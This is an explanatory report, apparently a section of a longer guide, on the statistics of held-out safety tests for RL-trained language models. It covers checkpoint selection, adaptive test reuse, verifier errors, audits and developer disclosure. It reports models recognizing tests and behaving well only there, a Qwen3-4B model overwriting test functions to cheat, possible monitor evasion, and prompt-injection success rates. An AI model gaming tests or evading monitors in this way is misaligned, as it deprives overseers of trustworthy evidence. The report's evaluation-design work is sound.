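If a policy fails on a share $q$ of prompts, its chance of getting through $n$ independent prompts without a failure is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-q)^n$$

A policy that fails on 1 percent of prompts has a $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9 percent, chance of producing no failures in 300 prompts, and a policy with a higher failure rate has an even smaller chance. So if a policy has no failures in 300 prompts, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

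The true rate could still be too high. If users sent 100,000 such requests a day, a policy that failed on 0.9 percent of them would fail 900 times a day.

The limit also depends on the prompts being independent and typical of the requests that matter. If the 300 prompts are 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the policy responds the same way to every wording, the developer has tested only 30 cases, and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. Missed failures also raise the limit, from 1.0 to about 1.2 percent if the verifier misses one in five.

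False alarms are a bigger problem for a pass mark of zero failures. If the verifier wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, a perfectly safe policy will get three flags on average and pass only 5 percent of the time, so people need to review the flagged answers before the team decides whether the policy failed.

A larger test can allow a few failures without making bad policies more likely to pass. The table compares two pass marks, and a policy with a 1 percent failure rate has a 4.9 percent chance of passing under either one.

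| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 | Chance of at most two in 630 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 0.01% | below 0.001% |

The smaller test would reject about a quarter of policies that fail only once in a thousand prompts. Grading another 330 answers adds little to the million or so verifier calls in a medical training run, although expert review would cost extra.

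### Choosing among checkpoints

Now suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, each of which truly fails 3 percent of the time, and gives each an independent test of 100 prompts. A single checkpoint has a $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8 percent, chance of a clean result. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets a clean result is

$$1-(1-0.97^{100})^{20} \approx 0.62$$

The developer therefore has a 62 percent chance of finding a checkpoint that looks perfect, although all 20 are equally unsafe. If all the checkpoints answered the same 100 prompts, they would tend to fail on the same ones, and the chance would be between 5 and 62 percent.

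The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. With 300 prompts, the checkpoint would have about a 0.01 percent chance of another clean result. Alternatively, the developer could test each checkpoint on 197 prompts from the start, which lowers the chance that any of the 20 gets a clean result to about 5 percent.

Public rankings of language models have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies tested several private versions of a model and published only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this and found that testing 20 versions raised the highest score by about 50 points over no private testing. These versions may really differ in quality, so choosing among them can improve the model as well as exaggerate its score.

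### Reusing the same prompts

The calculations so far assume that the developer doesn't use one test result to decide what to try next. In practice, a developer might see a poor safety score, change the training rubric and test again on the same prompts. The next policy then depends on the test results, even if those results are never used in the reward.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could predict the labels of new examples better than half the time. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training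 set. On the same held-out examples, the classifier appeared to be right more than 63 percent of the time.

The analyst used the held-out data only to decide which attributes to keep. A developer who drops a training criterion whenever the held-out safety score falls makes the same kind of choice.

Their first remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy. If the training and held-out averages differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the algorithm returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once it reaches the limit, it stops answering. In the simulation, this prevented the false result. When Dwork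 and colleagues made 20 of the attributes truly informative, the analyst could still use them to build a good classifier.

Thresholdout suits a developer who applies the same criteria to training and held-out prompts. It is less suitable for reserved criteria, because scores on them can differ from scores on the rewarded criteria for reasons other than overfitting, and every such difference would use up the budget.

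A second method, SparseValidate, is closer to a safety check because it gives only yes-or-no answers. It limits both the total number of questions and the number that come back as failures. Its guarantee rests on counting what the analyst could have learned. If the answers so far contain $k$ bits of information, they have at most $2^k$ possible values, and

$$P(\text{misleading result}) \le 2^k\,\beta$$

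where $\beta$ is the chance of a misleading result for a policy chosen without any knowledge of the test.

If a developer reuses the same 300 prompts and requires zero failures, a policy that fails 3 percent of the time has a probability $\beta = 0.97^{300}$, or about 0.011 percent, of passing the first test. Five earlier pass-or-fail results have at most 32 possible histories, so the chance that such a policy passes the sixth test is at most $32\beta$, or 0.34 percent. After nine results, the limit is 5.5 percent for the tenth test.

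Exact scores reveal much more. The number of failures in 300 prompts can take 301 values, so one earlier exact score raises the limit to 3.2 percent. After two exact scores, the formula no longer gives any guarantee. Reading the policy's failed answers would reveal even more.

If the developer stops at the first pass, repeated testing does little harm. A developer who reaches a sixth test can have seen only one sequence of results, five failures. The chance that a policy with a 3 percent failure rate passes any of the six tests is at most about 0.06 percent. This is a good reason for the testing team to report only pass or fail and keep the failed answers to itself.

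*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine learning competitions, in which participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a hidden set of labels. It describes a participant who submits many random guesses, keeps those that are right at least half the time, and takes a majority vote among them. The kept guesses agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The vote scores well on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on another 8,000.

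Their Ladder algorithm gives a participant a new score only when it clearly beats that participant's previous best. Otherwise it repeats the old score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the leaderboard then has to be accurate only about the best model so far, which is easier than being accurate about every submission. An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 can therefore multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10, but it multiplies the Ladder's limit by only about 1.4.

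But ordinary reuse may do much less damage than a deliberate attack. Blum and Hardt reran a real photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions and found that the ordinary leaderboard had produced little overfitting and that the Ladder gave almost the same ranking. They suggest that participants who only check whether a submission clearly beats their last one behave much as the Ladder would require. A developer who uses a safety test for a few clear decisions probably leaks little information, but an automatic search that adjusts training after every small change in the score is closer to the attack.

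All this theory concerns luck in the choice of prompts. It can't help if the criterion itself is a poor measure of safety.

### Shared verifiers, published tests and test awareness

A check that uses the same verifier as the reward is likely to repeat the verifier's mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves more generally that nobody can tell from the training record alone, however detailed, whether all the answers the verifier accepted are correct. Suppose the verifier accepts the same answers in two cases, but some of them are wrong in the second. It gives the same rewards in both cases, so the policy gets the same updates and writes the same answers, and every number the developer could record during training is the same.

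The developer therefore needs information from another source, such as an expert, a log of actions or a different verifier. Moya and colleagues add that knowledge of the task can sometimes provide this. For example, if an agent keeps earning credit on a criterion about permission although its software has no way to ask for permission, some of that credit must be wrong.

Using several model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* criticizes Anthropic's alignment assessment partly because its model judges were very similar. The paper argues that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes beyond its evidence, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

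Publishing a test makes it easier for others to check a result, but the prompts or answers can then end up in later training data. Leaks can also affect the test itself. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it updated a blacklist and reran some problems with leaks removed, and 8 of 11 answers were still correct. A developer can publish a few examples, keep the rest private, and write new prompts once the private ones have been used too often.

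A model can recognize a test by its style even when the prompts are kept secret, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a policy recognizes half of 300 test prompts and always behaves well on those. If the test finds no failures, only the other 150 prompts are evidence of how the policy normally behaves, so the upper limit on its normal failure rate is 2 percent instead of 1. The developer usually wouldn't know which prompts to exclude. Test prompts based on real requests are harder to recognize, and the developer can also compare test results with what the policy does after release.

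### What audits can correct

Moya and colleagues also show how to repair training with a limited number of *audits*, in which an expert or another trusted source checks whether an answer the verifier accepted is correct. The method uses the wrong answers to estimate which change to the policy would make such errors less common. It removes the part of this change that would alter how fast the verifier's acceptance rate rises, then adds the rest to the normal update. The policy therefore shifts from wrong accepted answers to correct ones.

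The test used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, which had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those digits were right. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2 percent when a random quarter of them were.

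The version of the method that estimates the full effect from random audits weights each audited error by the inverse of its chance of selection. An error counts four times if one in four is audited, but it would count a hundred times if the rate were one in a hundred, so a few unusual cases could send the update in the wrong direction. A 25 percent audit is cheap when software can check the digits, but it would be expensive if a doctor had to read the answers. The method also assumes that audits are accurate, and its theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

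Random selection matters because the guarantee covers only answers that could have been chosen for audit. If auditors read only short answers, for example, the policy could still learn to hide errors in long ones.

These audits change the policy, so they are part of training. A developer who uses them still needs a separate set of audits to test the result.

### Responding to a failure

If a policy fails the check, the developer can discard it, return to an earlier checkpoint, fix the cause, or add the failed criterion to the reward.

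Discarding the run preserves the check best, because the training team learns only that the policy failed. But it costs the most, and a second run with the same settings may turn out differently. *Steering RL Training*, a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, repeated each set-up three times. Most runs with some countermeasure against cheating ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40 to 60 percent. A developer who looked at only one run could draw the wrong conclusion about a training method.

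Going back to an earlier checkpoint saves part of the run. It works best when the problem appeared suddenly, as it did in the Qwen model that showed no harm gap for the first half of training. But if the developer resumes training with the same reward, the problem will probably return. The developer also needs to test the earlier checkpoint on new prompts, since they used the old ones to choose it.

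Someone usually has to read the failed answers to fix the cause, which might be a wrong weight, a verifier error or an instruction in the training environment. The team can show the training staff some of the failures and keep the other prompts hidden from them, although a test on those prompts is then less independent.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built evaluations from these failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Such evaluations help show whether the known problems are gone. But because the same failures guided the repair, different cases would better test whether the model had become safer in general.

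A developer can also work around a problem without retraining. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the instructions claude.ai gives the model, and is working on the problems in training for future releases. New instructions take effect quickly, but they protect only people who use a service that includes them.

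Adding the failed criterion to the reward may be the most direct way to change the policy's behaviour. *Steering RL Training* tested this approach by using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems that the model could also pass by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without a countermeasure, the trained models cheated in about 79 percent of test cases. The project then used several monitors to detect cheating, and either reduced the reward for flagged answers or left them out of the update.

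With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero. Leaving out the flagged answers reduced it to 0.9 percent, perhaps because the remaining answers included correct ones that also tried to overwrite the test. A monitor based on the model's activations was only 80 percent accurate during training, yet penalties based on it also reduced cheating to zero. Less accurate monitors tended to leave the model worse at programming, since they also penalized honest answers.

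In the runs where the model learned to cheat despite an imperfect monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first ten and last ten steps. In one run, answers became much longer, and the monitor was worse at judging long answers. There were too few of these runs to show that the model had learned to evade the monitor.

When a developer moves a reserved criterion into the reward, they need to add a replacement to the reserved set, preferably one written before retraining begins. The replacement has to test something different, as the access-rights criterion did in the shared-server example, so rewording the old criterion isn't enough. Over time, these replacements use up the criteria that are easiest to write and check. A developer with few good criteria may do better to fix the cause of a failure first and reward a reserved criterion only if that doesn't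 work.

### What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, show part of this practice. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a set of pre-deployment evaluations. But a test run before deployment isn't necessarily held out, because the developer may have used earlier results to adjust training. To judge a safety score, a reader would need to know whether the test's prompts or criteria were used in training and how many versions of the model the developer tested.

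OpenAI's effort to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought is a large-scale example of holding out evidence. In some of its training, graders saw the chain of thought anyway. Redwood Research discussed the incident with OpenAI staff and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. An outside review can test the company's reasoning, but the reviewers still depend on the company for much of the evidence.

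OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't appear to make the reasoning of the company's models meaningfully less useful to a monitor. OpenAI has since released datasets and code from this work so that other developers can run the tests. Some tests depend on private or restricted data, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI or an authorized reviewer for those results.

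External tests can reveal problems that a developer's own tests miss. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post, discusses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan in which malicious instructions hidden in Claude Opus 4.6's input succeeded 14.8 percent of the time without extended thinking and 21.7 percent with it. Anthropic hadn't found the same effect in its other tests and was still investigating. The disagreement alone doesn't show which tests were right.

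Developers also use tests to decide whether to start or continue training. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Outsiders would need the test results and the conditions for resuming to judge whether the evidence justified ending such a hold.

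Legal frameworks add some disclosure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers externally deployed models and, for risks from models getting around oversight, some that the company uses internally. But a company's statement that it follows the code doesn't let an outsider confirm that a particular test stayed out of training.

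If the weights are public, outsiders can run secret prompts on their own machines. If the model is available only through the developer's service, every test sends the prompts to the developer, who could store them. An outside tester should therefore use some prompts only once, or get the developer to agree not to store them.

A developer could make its claims easier to check by publishing a cryptographic hash of the reserved rubric before training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file gives a different code. After training, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that the developer had not replaced the rubric or lowered its written pass mark. The auditor would still need the access records, the training data and the results for every policy tested to find out whether anyone had used the rubric during training.
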